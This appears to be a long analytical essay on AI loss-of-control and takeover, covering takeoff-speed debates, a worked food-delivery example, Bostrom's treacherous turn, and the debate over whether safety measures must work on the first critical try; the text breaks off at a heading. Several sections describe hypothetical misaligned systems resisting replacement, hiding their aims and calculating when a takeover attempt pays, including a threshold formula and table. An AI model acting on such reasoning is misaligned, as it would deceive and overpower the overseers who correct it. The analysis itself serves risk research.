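In a hypothetical case from the study, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots, and staff check samples of its work. In one version, the agent discovers patterns that predict plots better than the agency's list of terms. Staff see that it is ignoring the terms and force it to use them, which makes it more likely to miss a plot. In another version, staff know that the agent makes mistakes but have come to rely on it too much to change it.

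The study cites other applications of the method, including Simon Mylius's analysis of an AI coding agent that could insert hidden security flaws. These exercises show that the method can produce a useful list of causes, but they don't show how common each cause is. The study also leaves out systems with several interacting AI agents, which matter a great deal in the gradual scenarios.

Leveson's account of how control decays is more directly relevant. She observed that control systems often deteriorate well before an accident. Organisations become complacent because nothing has gone wrong, and operators' understanding falls behind changes in the system. Weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. Investigators then tend to fix whatever set off the accident, when they should ask why the organisation let its controls deteriorate. Regular audits can find such weaknesses before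 an accident.

### How slow dependence makes an abrupt loss possible

The combined view is that people slowly come to depend on AI, and this dependence makes a sudden loss of control possible. Kasirzadeh's pathway, the second half of Christiano's post and Leveson's account of accidents all follow this pattern, as did the Flash Crash of 2010.

Chin compares sudden loss of control to the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, the governing coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%. The coup also fits the combined view, because the government had long depended on the army's obedience and lost it that day.

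People can regain control quickly, by switching AI systems off and managing without them, or slowly, by training staff and building up reserves while the systems keep working. Growing dependence rules out the quick method. The slow one remains possible as long as the systems cooperate, but a faulty update could end that cooperation in a day, leaving people with neither method.

### The point of no return

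The point of no return is the date after which people can no longer regain control. It can come years before anyone notices. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, it is the date when recoverability, R, falls below 0.1 and stays there.

Suppose that at the start of 2028, an isolated country hands its food deliveries over to AI agents. It has enough food in storage for 30 days, and people could restart deliveries by hand in six days on average. Because the agents are efficient, the country lets its stocks shrink by three days' worth each year. Experienced dispatchers retire, so restarting by hand takes three days longer each year. The agents are misaligned from the beginning and would stop all deliveries if anyone tried to replace them, but nobody knows this.

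People regain control if they restart deliveries before the food runs out. If the restart time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five days, then

R = Φ((b − r)/5)

where *b* is the number of days the food lasts, *r* is the average restart time in days, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Start of | Food lasts | Restart takes | R |
|---|---|---|---|
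| 2028 | 30 days | 6 days | Over 0.99 |
| 2030 | 24 days | 12 days | 0.99 |
| 2031 | 21 days | 15 days | 0.88 |
| 2032 | 18 days | 18 days | 0.50 |
| 2033 | 15 days | 21 days | 0.12 |
| 2034 | 12 days | 24 days | Under 0.01 |
| 2037 | 3 days | 33 days | Under 0.01 |

R falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 26 months, between December 2030 and January 2033. If the country's response time is a year, the loss is gradual. Nothing unusual happens in January 2033, and food keeps arriving on time.

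At the start of 2037, the government tries to replace the agents. Deliveries stop, and the food runs out three days later. Newspapers report that the country lost control of its food supply that week. The same attempt would almost certainly have failed in 2034, but a judge who relied on the newspapers would conclude that R had collapsed in three days and would count the case as a sudden loss. To date the loss correctly, the judge has to determine the last time an attempt would have succeeded.

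The same week in 2037 would be a real case of sudden loss if the agents had cooperated until a faulty update that week made them stop deliveries and resist correction. R would still have been high before the update, because the government could have rebuilt its stocks and trained new dispatchers while the agents kept working. The update would have removed that option in a day. The country would have survived the same update in 2028, because it had 30 days of food and needed only six days to restart deliveries.

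The newspaper reports could be identical in both versions, which differ in how the agents would have reacted if the government had tried to replace them earlier. The government could have tested this in 2034 by taking one region back from the agents, but misaligned agents might have given up that region to keep the rest.

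## Checking whether AI capability could jump ahead of safeguards

In the food-delivery example, the country lost control because its stocks shrank and its dispatchers retired. The agents never became more capable. People who expect a sudden loss often imagine instead that society stays as it is while AI improves so quickly that the safeguards stop working before developers have better ones. AI outpacing its safeguards in this way is the first of the five conditions for a takeover.

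Either a discontinuity in capability or a smooth but very steep rise would meet this condition. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Even a moderate takeoff could be over before a safeguard that takes two years to develop is ready.

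Before looking at the evidence, anyone judging this condition has to decide which ability to track, which past trend to compare it with, and how far above the trend counts as a jump. They also have to decide whether to date an advance from when a developer has it or when the public gets it.

### The intelligence explosion

Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

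In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the open question is whether an AI system that uses its improvements to improve itself further would gain more or less with each round. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies out if it is below one. The reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

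The output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that a small change in conditions can make a manageable process unmanageable, though Yudkowsky does not claim that AI resembles uranium.

He describes three possibilities for AI. If the returns are well below one, extra thinking yields less and less, and progress fizzles out. If they are slightly above one, AI adds to economic growth gradually, as earlier inventions did. If they are far above one, an AI system improves its own software or acquires more computers, and gets much better before anyone could build a chip factory. Even the middle possibility could involve fast growth. He attributes roughly that view to the economist Robin Hanson, who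 predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people's inventions built on each other over decades. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

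Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008). According to the theory, changes in how improvement itself works cause the great accelerations, so writing and science should have caused some of the largest. Hanson doubted that they did. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had arisen several times before industry without much effect, and he guessed that the formation of networks of specialists was what caused industry. So an AI system that could rewrite itself might still lack the knowledge to do so usefully.

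Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of how well a process finds improvements. For example, wolves that hunt better but need more food will replace the old ones, yet there may be fewer wolves in total. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed to connect them to some other data. That demand is fair, and it applies to much of the case for an intelligence explosion.

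### Chimpanzees, humans and the "sharp left turn"

The best-known evidence for a jump comes from human evolution. Astral Codex Ten points out that neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. If AI worked the same way, many similar-sized improvements could have modest effects before one had an enormous effect.

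Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technology or science, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their products useful, so they would quickly adopt any simple change that made a product ten times better. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales rise suddenly when it sets one up, but few companies make that mistake.

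*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that AI developers do not select for intelligence directly either. Nobody knows how to measure it, so they train systems on narrow stand-ins for it, and they too could stumble on something much more general. One reader replied that evolution may have started selecting for general intelligence very late, and then made fast but continuous progress. Human evolution shows that a small change in design can have very large effects, but it is weak evidence that AI developers will come across such a change suddenly.

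In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares used the same comparison to predict a "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system will at some point begin to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment with its developers' intentions will not carry over to those fields. He argues that many kinds of training push a system towards accurate reasoning, because it is useful everywhere, while nothing comparable pushes it towards its developers' goals. In his analogy, evolution shaped people to reproduce, but they invented condoms once they could reason well enough.

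If he is right, a single change would make the system more capable and also break the safeguards developers had trained into it, such as its willingness to let people shut it down. The system would not have to improve itself, since humans came to dominate other animals without redesigning their own brains.

Soares admits that his view is hard to test. He expects little new evidence before it is too late, so people who doubt him now will probably still doubt him then. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he cannot say in advance which thresholds. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capability. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems would have and how closely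 people would supervise them.

### Christiano's test, and what it measures

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a continuous acceleration in AI progress is more likely than a breakthrough by a small group. He reasoned that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to make, and that this earlier AI would already transform the world. He proposed testing this view by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

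World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. If Christiano is right, people would notice extraordinary change before the most powerful systems arrived, and could use the time to test weaker ones. However, Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

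When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky granted that every invention has forerunners but denied that they have to matter. An hour before the Chicago reactor started, its pile could almost sustain a chain reaction, but that was of little use as a warning. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Similarly, an AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, because its operators would catch it if it acted.

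He also doubted that useful AI would noticeably raise world output before then. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay came from approving and distributing it. An AI system that designed one in an hour would barely help. He therefore expected ordinary growth to continue until the world ended abruptly.

Even gradual progress could fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI might grow steadily but remain too small a part of the economy to matter until shortly before it became transformative. A reply to the post shows that the result depends on the growth rate. Suppose that AI can do any work people do, that human output stays at 100 units a year, and that AI output triples every year. In the year after AI output reaches 100, total output doubles from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, it rose from 101 to 200, just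 short of doubling, so even a little growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling before the one-year doubling.

If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 12.5 and takes the total from 112.5 to 225. In the four years before that, AI had added only about an eighth to world output, so the test fails even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve. A failed test would therefore show that people had little economic warning, but not that capability had jumped.

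We also learn little about safeguards from this test. A system could learn to defeat them without producing anything that people buy, and a developer could use its best system internally for months before it had any effect on the economy.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology to find out how common jumps are. The researchers looked for likely examples of jumps, found historical data and extrapolated each trend from its own past. They then measured how many years ahead of the trend each advance came. For example, suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

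The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as "large". They classed a jump as "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with the past trend.

| | Ten years or more | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

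*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events in the last column. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

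Twelve of the 38 trends is 32%, but the researchers treat this figure as an upper bound because they picked trends that they expected to contain jumps. They also warn of unreliable data and probable small errors. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those would be confirmed by closer study, which would make the share 8%.

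Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. One was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which AlexNet, an influential neural network, won in 2012. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo, a program that contained few new ideas but broke the trend in the game of Go.

A ten-year threshold is far too high for judging risks to safeguards. If developers need a year to replace a safeguard, an advance that comes two years early could defeat it, but the survey would not count that advance as a jump. The survey suggests that leaps as large as the one to nuclear weapons are rare, but it provides little evidence about smaller leaps that could also matter.

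The survey offers some support for Christiano's reply about evolution. Jumps appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a desirable feature other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of ships, but in only two of the six that tracked how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton one person could process in a day. This fits the idea that progress is smoother on whatever people are directly trying to improve. The pattern is also worrying, because developers do not usually try to make AI good at defeating their own safeguards. That ability would be a by-product, like the size of a ship, and so might be more likely to jump. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are so few trends and none were chosen at random.

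Grace also explains how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903, the Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that record-breaking ocean liners reached only around 1909. But planes could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, so they got faster for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing it. In 1919 their range became long enough, and the record roughly quadrupled in a single flight.

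AI systems could likewise improve for years at most of the skills needed to defeat a safeguard while still lacking an essential one. Once they gained that skill, they could suddenly defeat the safeguard. Grace points out that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that came with the first intercontinental missile. Developers could predict a similar jump in AI systems' ability to defeat safeguards by testing each skill separately, provided they know which skills matter.

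### When AI research speeds up AI research

Whether software can improve itself explosively depends on how hard each improvement is to find compared with how much it speeds up the search for the next one. In a simple model, let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Let *r* be the number of times *S* doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling *S* also doubles the amount of research done each month.

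Each doubling of *S* then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and AI does that research twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than one, which makes the factor less than one, and fades if *r* is less than one. The table shows an example of each, using a made-up figure of six months for the first doubling.

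| Doubling | Months if *r* = 2 | Months if *r* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Third | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 17.0 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 24.0 |
| All five | About 17 | About 67 |

In both runs the software becomes 32 times better, which is five doublings. This takes less than a year and a half in the first run and more than five and a half years in the second. If developers needed five months to adapt their safeguards to each doubling, they would fall behind from the second doubling on in the first run but always be in time in the second. Neither run contains a discontinuity. Taken literally, the first run would produce infinitely many doublings in about 20 months, so something the model leaves out would have to stop it.

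In reality, people still do part of the research, and progress also depends on chips and money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several such feedback loops and finds that the acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose that making AI systems 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research makes AI systems 1.2% better. The product is 0.6, so an initial gain of 1% brings a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. The total gain, including the first 1%, approaches 2.5%. If the product were above one, each further gain would be larger than the last.

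From a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, although they seem to be getting stronger. Their September 2026 paper is good evidence that no self-sustaining explosion was under way then. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because the loops could keep strengthening until they sustain themselves, and with such rough estimates nobody could be sure when that happened.

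They also distinguish narrow from broad capability. AI systems might become much better at benchmarks for AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. A rapid rise on those benchmarks would then overstate how fast AI was approaching general human ability. The relevant measure for safeguards is how good a system is at the particular skills it would need to get past them, rather than its benchmark scores or its general ability.

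### Davidson's model and the shortage of computing power

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a more detailed model in January 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better software. It then estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Davidson guessed that this would take between ten and a billion times as much effective compute, most likely around 10,000 times. In the model, progress speeds up along the way because impressive systems attract investment and capable ones help with research.

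The model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty minor ones. Davidson ran it many times, drawing each input's value from a range. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, and then one to twelve months to become far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks.

One calculation shows why the last stage is so short. Suppose 20,000 good researchers currently take two years to double the quality of AI software, or 40,000 years of work in total. By the time AI matches people, the easy improvements will be gone, so suppose a doubling then takes 100 times as much work, or four million years. A tenth of the computing power used to train such a system could then run 100 million copies of it. Dividing the work among them gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though the original estimate is about a month.

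Copies cannot necessarily share the work so neatly. Some research has to happen in order, and much of it involves long training runs on scarce chips. Once the copies had done everything that needs only thought, they might have to wait for a training run to finish or a chip factory to open. Economists describe such bottlenecks with a formula like this one, which for simplicity gives labour and computing power equal weight:

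Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is research output, *L* is labour, *C* is computing power, and ρ sets how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. *Y*, *L* and *C* all start at 1. Davidson chose ρ = −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. If *C* stays at 1 and labour grows a hundredfold, output rises only 3.3 times, and no amount of labour can raise it more than fourfold. As ρ approaches zero, fixed computing power limits output less. At zero, the same increase in labour raises output tenfold, and there is no upper limit.

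A shortage of computing power could therefore prevent an explosion. But research at four times the usual speed would still fit a year of progress into three months. If a new generation of AI came every three months, a safeguard that took six months to build would arrive two generations late. Better software might also ease the shortage by getting more out of each chip.

Astral Codex Ten reports that most changes to Davidson's inputs moved the date of the acceleration but did not remove it. The acceleration disappeared if extra researchers hardly helped or if bottlenecks dominated, which the blog's author thought required values unlike those in the real economy. But it also disappeared under a set of cautious inputs that kept both of those values at their usual level. The author suspects that forecasters adjust such models until they match current opinion, and he already considered Davidson's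 date for a surge in AI investment, around 2034, much too late. The model also doesn't address the possibility that worries Yudkowsky most, a new method that works far better than current ones and makes the old trend in computing power irrelevant.

Capability is probably more likely to outrun safeguards through fast but continuous acceleration than through a new method, because acceleration needs only a feedback loop that already exists in a weak form. Acceleration would also be easier to notice in advance, since the time between improvements would shrink before it became too short for safeguards to keep up.

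### Jumps that come from the measurement

Steady progress can look like a jump because of how people score it. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a system gets credit only if all of them are right. If its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, 98% and then 99%, its score on the whole task goes from 0.5% to 8%, 36% and 61%. Giving credit for each step would show only the gradual rise from 90% to 99%.

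Both scores are valid. If a safeguard fails only when a system gets all 50 steps right, it really does go from reliable to unreliable with a small increase in the system's ability. In that case, the judge should use the all-or-nothing score to check whether the safeguard holds, and the per-step score to predict when it will fail.

The choice of task can matter as much. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to carry one. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, and by that measure the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But Grace notes that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable would have been no advance on a measure based on long letters.

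Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that ship size had been growing exponentially. But warships of the period had been growing faster than exponentially, and compared with that trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Similarly, someone who measures AI progress against an older, slower trend will find a jump where progress has only accelerated.

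An AI agent's test score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test, so a better harness can make the gap between two models look larger than it is. Suppose an old model solves 40% of the tasks in a simple harness and its successor solves 70% in a better one. If the old model solves 65% in the better harness, the new model accounts for only five of the 30 points. Comparing the models requires running both in the same harness.

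The other 25 points are still a real gain in what the system can do. This gain does not require a new model, because a customer can write a better harness for one already in use. Developers who tested their safeguards only against the simple harness would then have underestimated the system they were trying to contain.

A test can also hide a jump in capability. Once one model solves nearly every task, the next can score only slightly higher, however much more capable it is. Scores that level off near the maximum are therefore not evidence that progress has slowed.

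### Smooth progress that arrives in steps

Most people encounter AI one release at a time. If capability inside a company doubled every four months and the company released a model once a year, the public would see an eightfold jump with each release and no change in between. If the company released a model every four months, the public would see capability double each time.

Progress can also seem sudden because people care about some levels of ability more than others. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI system whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a better benchmark score, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but few people would be paying attention in the first.

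Anyone checking whether capability itself jumped should date each advance from when the developer first had it, because release dates make progress look more abrupt than it was. But a hospital or bank does experience a sudden jump, since it can test its defences only against models it can use. In the example with yearly releases, the developer's staff could adjust their safeguards after each doubling, while the hospital would face three doublings at once.

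## Checking whether AI systems could turn all at once without warning

The second condition for a sudden takeover is that many AI systems turn against people at once, without useful warning. A system that could defeat its safeguards might never try to. If several weak attempts came first, developers could study them and improve the safeguards.

Whoever judges this condition must decide how serious an incident has to be to count as a warning, and how close together in time the systems have to act to count as turning all at once. They must also decide whether a thousand copies of one model count as one system or a thousand, which can change the answer.

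### Bostrom's treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how people could come to trust a system that later turns on them. In his story, AI gradually comes to run trains, cars and weapons. A driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, and a drone kills civilians. Investigators blame the software's poor judgement, so engineers build smarter systems. These have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer.

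Then a research group builds a far more general system and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as the researchers make it more intelligent. By now the people who warned about AI have been wrong many times, and whole industries depend on the technology. The researchers let the system out, and once it is strong enough to win, it acts against them.

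The people in the story pay attention to the data, but all of it comes from systems too weak to gain anything by turning against humans. Collecting more of the same data would only make people more confident.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. A system that expects its successor to have the same goals might not resist being shut down. It might even malfunction on purpose so that engineers think they have learned something and trust the next system more. In another of his examples, developers tell a system to make their project's sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes capable enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, it has no plan to betray anyone, so developers who examined its motives would have found nothing to worry about.

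### When acting pays more than complying

Simple arithmetic shows how behaviour can flip when nothing else changes abruptly. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system, a failed attempt is worth *f*, and continued compliance is worth *c*. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth p + (1 − p)f on average. The system does better by acting when this exceeds *c*, or in other words when

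p > (c − f)/(1 − f)

With *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0, the threshold is 0.6. Suppose *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 over a year. The system complies for the first six months, until *p* reaches the threshold, and then attacks. Its aims never change and its capability never jumps, but anyone watching its behaviour sees perfect cooperation followed by an attack.

The threshold depends on what the system stands to lose:

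| Situation | *c* | *f* | Acts when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Developers are about to replace it | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| If it fails, a successor will probably pursue the same aims | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Developers reward it generously for cooperating | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

*Tales of Takeover in CCF-World*, another Astral Codex Ten post, describes a version of the last situation. A company or government promises misaligned systems a reward, such as a data centre of their own, if they admit to being misaligned. Researchers could then question them and recall other copies of the same model. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, worried more that people would break the promise than that the systems would reject it. The offer would also fail with a system that was almost certain to succeed in taking over, since no smaller reward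 would be worth as much to it.

A system may also comply now so that it can act later. Suppose *p* is 0.7 now and will be 0.95 in a year, and that the system gets nothing if its developers replace or retrain it before then. If it has a 90% chance of lasting the year unchanged, waiting is worth about 0.86, so it waits. If the chance is only 50%, waiting is worth about 0.48, so it acts now. Developers who frequently replace their models therefore push misaligned systems to act sooner, when they are more likely to fail. But because developers release models in steps, *p* could also jump between versions and skip the range in which a premature attempt was likely.

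### What the argument assumes

An AI system can gain from waiting only if it has goals that extend beyond its current task and survive retraining. A model that only tries to give a good answer to the question in front of it would gain nothing from having power next year. Some critics of Bostrom's argument say that this describes today's language models, which do what people ask because training taught them to. The models' good behaviour can't show whether the critics are right, since a system biding its time would behave well too. But the critics' explanation is simpler because it doesn't require a hidden plan.

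The system would also have to judge its chances of success accurately. It would need to know which safeguards exist, how well they work and how people would respond. It could not rehearse a takeover without giving itself away.

Finally, it has to conceal its aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to *King Lear*, in which two daughters make speeches about how much they love their father in order to get his kingdom. A misaligned system has a similar reason to pretend, because developers who discovered its aims would modify it or shut it down. The paper argues that current systems already show the basic abilities to deceive people, understand their own situation and plan ahead. But Lear's daughters only had to fool one man for a few minutes, while an AI system would have to hide its aims through millions of conversations, including some that developers designed to reveal them.

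A system without lasting aims would not make a treacherous turn. If it had such aims but was bad at judgment or concealment, it would still turn, but people would probably get a warning.

*takes on takeoff* gives a reason why even clumsy deception might not come first. A kind of thinking that fails in small networks might suddenly start to work in larger ones, and the models' aims and behaviour could change with it. Earlier models would have made no failed attempts at deception because they had no such aims. Alternatively, the kind of thinking that earlier models already used might pass a threshold. Some safeguards could then survive, because the network's internal structure would be much the same before and after. Nobody can yet say which is more likely.

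### How many warnings to expect

Systems that overestimate their chances should act too early and fail. How often this happens depends on whether they make their mistakes separately.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 misaligned systems, each of which acts if it believes *p* is above 0.6. The true value is 0.3, but each system has a 10% chance of overestimating it enough to act. Suppose also that copies of the same model make the same mistake.

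| The 20 systems | Chance of at least one early attempt | Systems involved in an early attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 different models | 88% | Usually one to four |
| Five models, four copies of each | 41% | Four, or a multiple of four |
| One model, 20 copies | 10% | All 20 |

On average, two systems act early in every row. With 20 different models, people will almost certainly see a small attempt and can learn from it. With one model, they will probably see nothing until *p* actually passes 0.6, and then all 20 systems will act. In the other 10% of cases, all 20 copies act early together and might succeed where one would have failed.

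The middle row may be the most realistic. In *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World*, Kokotajlo expects three to ten large companies to train the main models. He thinks that if companies adapt a model to different jobs mostly by giving it instructions, every copy will share the deepest values it got from the original training. Training each copy further could make their values more varied. Asked whether people should promote such variety to reduce the risk, he was not very enthusiastic, because the benefit depends on a long chain of assumptions.

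Copies of one model can share values and still make different mistakes. A copy that works in a bank learns different things from one that works in a laboratory, so they may judge their chances of success differently. Copies of one model should therefore give more warnings than the bottom row suggests, though fewer than the same number of different models.

If developers respond to a warning by withdrawing the systems that acted too early, those that remain will tend to be more patient or better at hiding. Developers would also need to find out why training produced the bad aims and check whether the same cause affected systems that had behaved well.

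Separate systems might still act at the same time. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) distinguishes several ways that AI systems could have a decisive strategic advantage. One system might be able to win alone, several might be able to win by coordinating, or several might win without coordinating because they all sought power, either within a short period or over a longer one.

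AI systems would be very unlikely to act at the same moment by chance, but Carlsmith points out that they can respond to the same events. A war or natural disaster could make an attempt to take control more promising for all of them. If other systems saw one try, they might join in, hoping to share the gains or fearing that they would be caught next. Developers could hinder coordination by cutting the channels between agents, like the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, but agents could still react to the same news.

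If a second AI system escapes six months after the first, people may have dealt with the first by then, but if it escapes only a few days later, they have to handle both at once. Carlsmith therefore thinks a loss of control that takes many attempts is easier to prevent when those attempts are spread over a long period than when they happen in a short one.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that safety measures have to work the first time AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, because developers can survive a failure and learn from it only before that point. Yudkowsky made the same argument in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that gradual progress does not remove the difficulty, since lessons learned before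 that point still have to hold after it.

*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) supports this with cases from engineering and war. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the physics, had experience from earlier probes, and could test equipment in a vacuum on Earth, but they could not test it in 11 months of weightlessness.

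His other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build in 1929. French commanders thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, giving them time to move troops there. In 1940 German forces came through faster than that. They crossed the border one unit after another, so the invasion was gradual in a sense, but France could not rebuild its defences between the arrival of the first unit and the next.

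Yudkowsky thinks AI is harder to test because the system can reason about the test. If someone repays a ten-dollar loan, that is little evidence about whether they would steal a billion dollars, because a person planning the theft would also have good reason to repay the loan.

Carlsmith replies that having only one chance is not alarming in itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if it contains a deadly poison, but it almost certainly does not. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. For AI, he thinks the main question is whether developers can learn enough in safer conditions. Paul Christiano expects that they can learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. The researcher Sam Marks adds that systems may try to deceive people before they are good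 at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

Yudkowsky agrees that developers can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they will learn enough. One reader of his 2026 post objected that the disagreement is therefore about how much would carry over to stronger systems, which the post does not establish. The objection is fair, because the loss of the Mars Observer shows that careful testing can miss a fatal fault but not how often it does, and plenty of other probes reached their destinations.

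Another reader asked whether the AI system would have the same problem. It would, at least in part, because it could not practise a takeover either and would have to rely on theory and on small experiments that nobody noticed. Both sides in a war have one chance, and one of them usually wins, so having one chance cannot by itself make failure likely. An important difference is that another system can try later if a takeover fails, but people who lose permanently cannot.

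People would therefore have to succeed repeatedly. If each of 50 successive models had a 2% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 64%. If developers instead halved the risk with every new model, starting from 2%, the total chance would stay below 4% however many models they built. The total risk depends on both how safe the first model is and how quickly safety improves afterwards.

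Carlsmith also suggests trying to avoid the situation. If the rest of the world stayed strong enough, no single AI system could take control even if it tried, so people would not have to depend on its good intentions. But keeping a very capable system in check might require other capable systems, and people would then depend on those systems not joining forces with it. Carlsmith sees some room for using tools that are not agents and technology that people can verify themselves, but he thinks some reliance on AI agents would be hard to avoid.

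The title of Jakub Kraus's Lawfare review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), indicates that he considers the matter open.

### Failing together without meaning to

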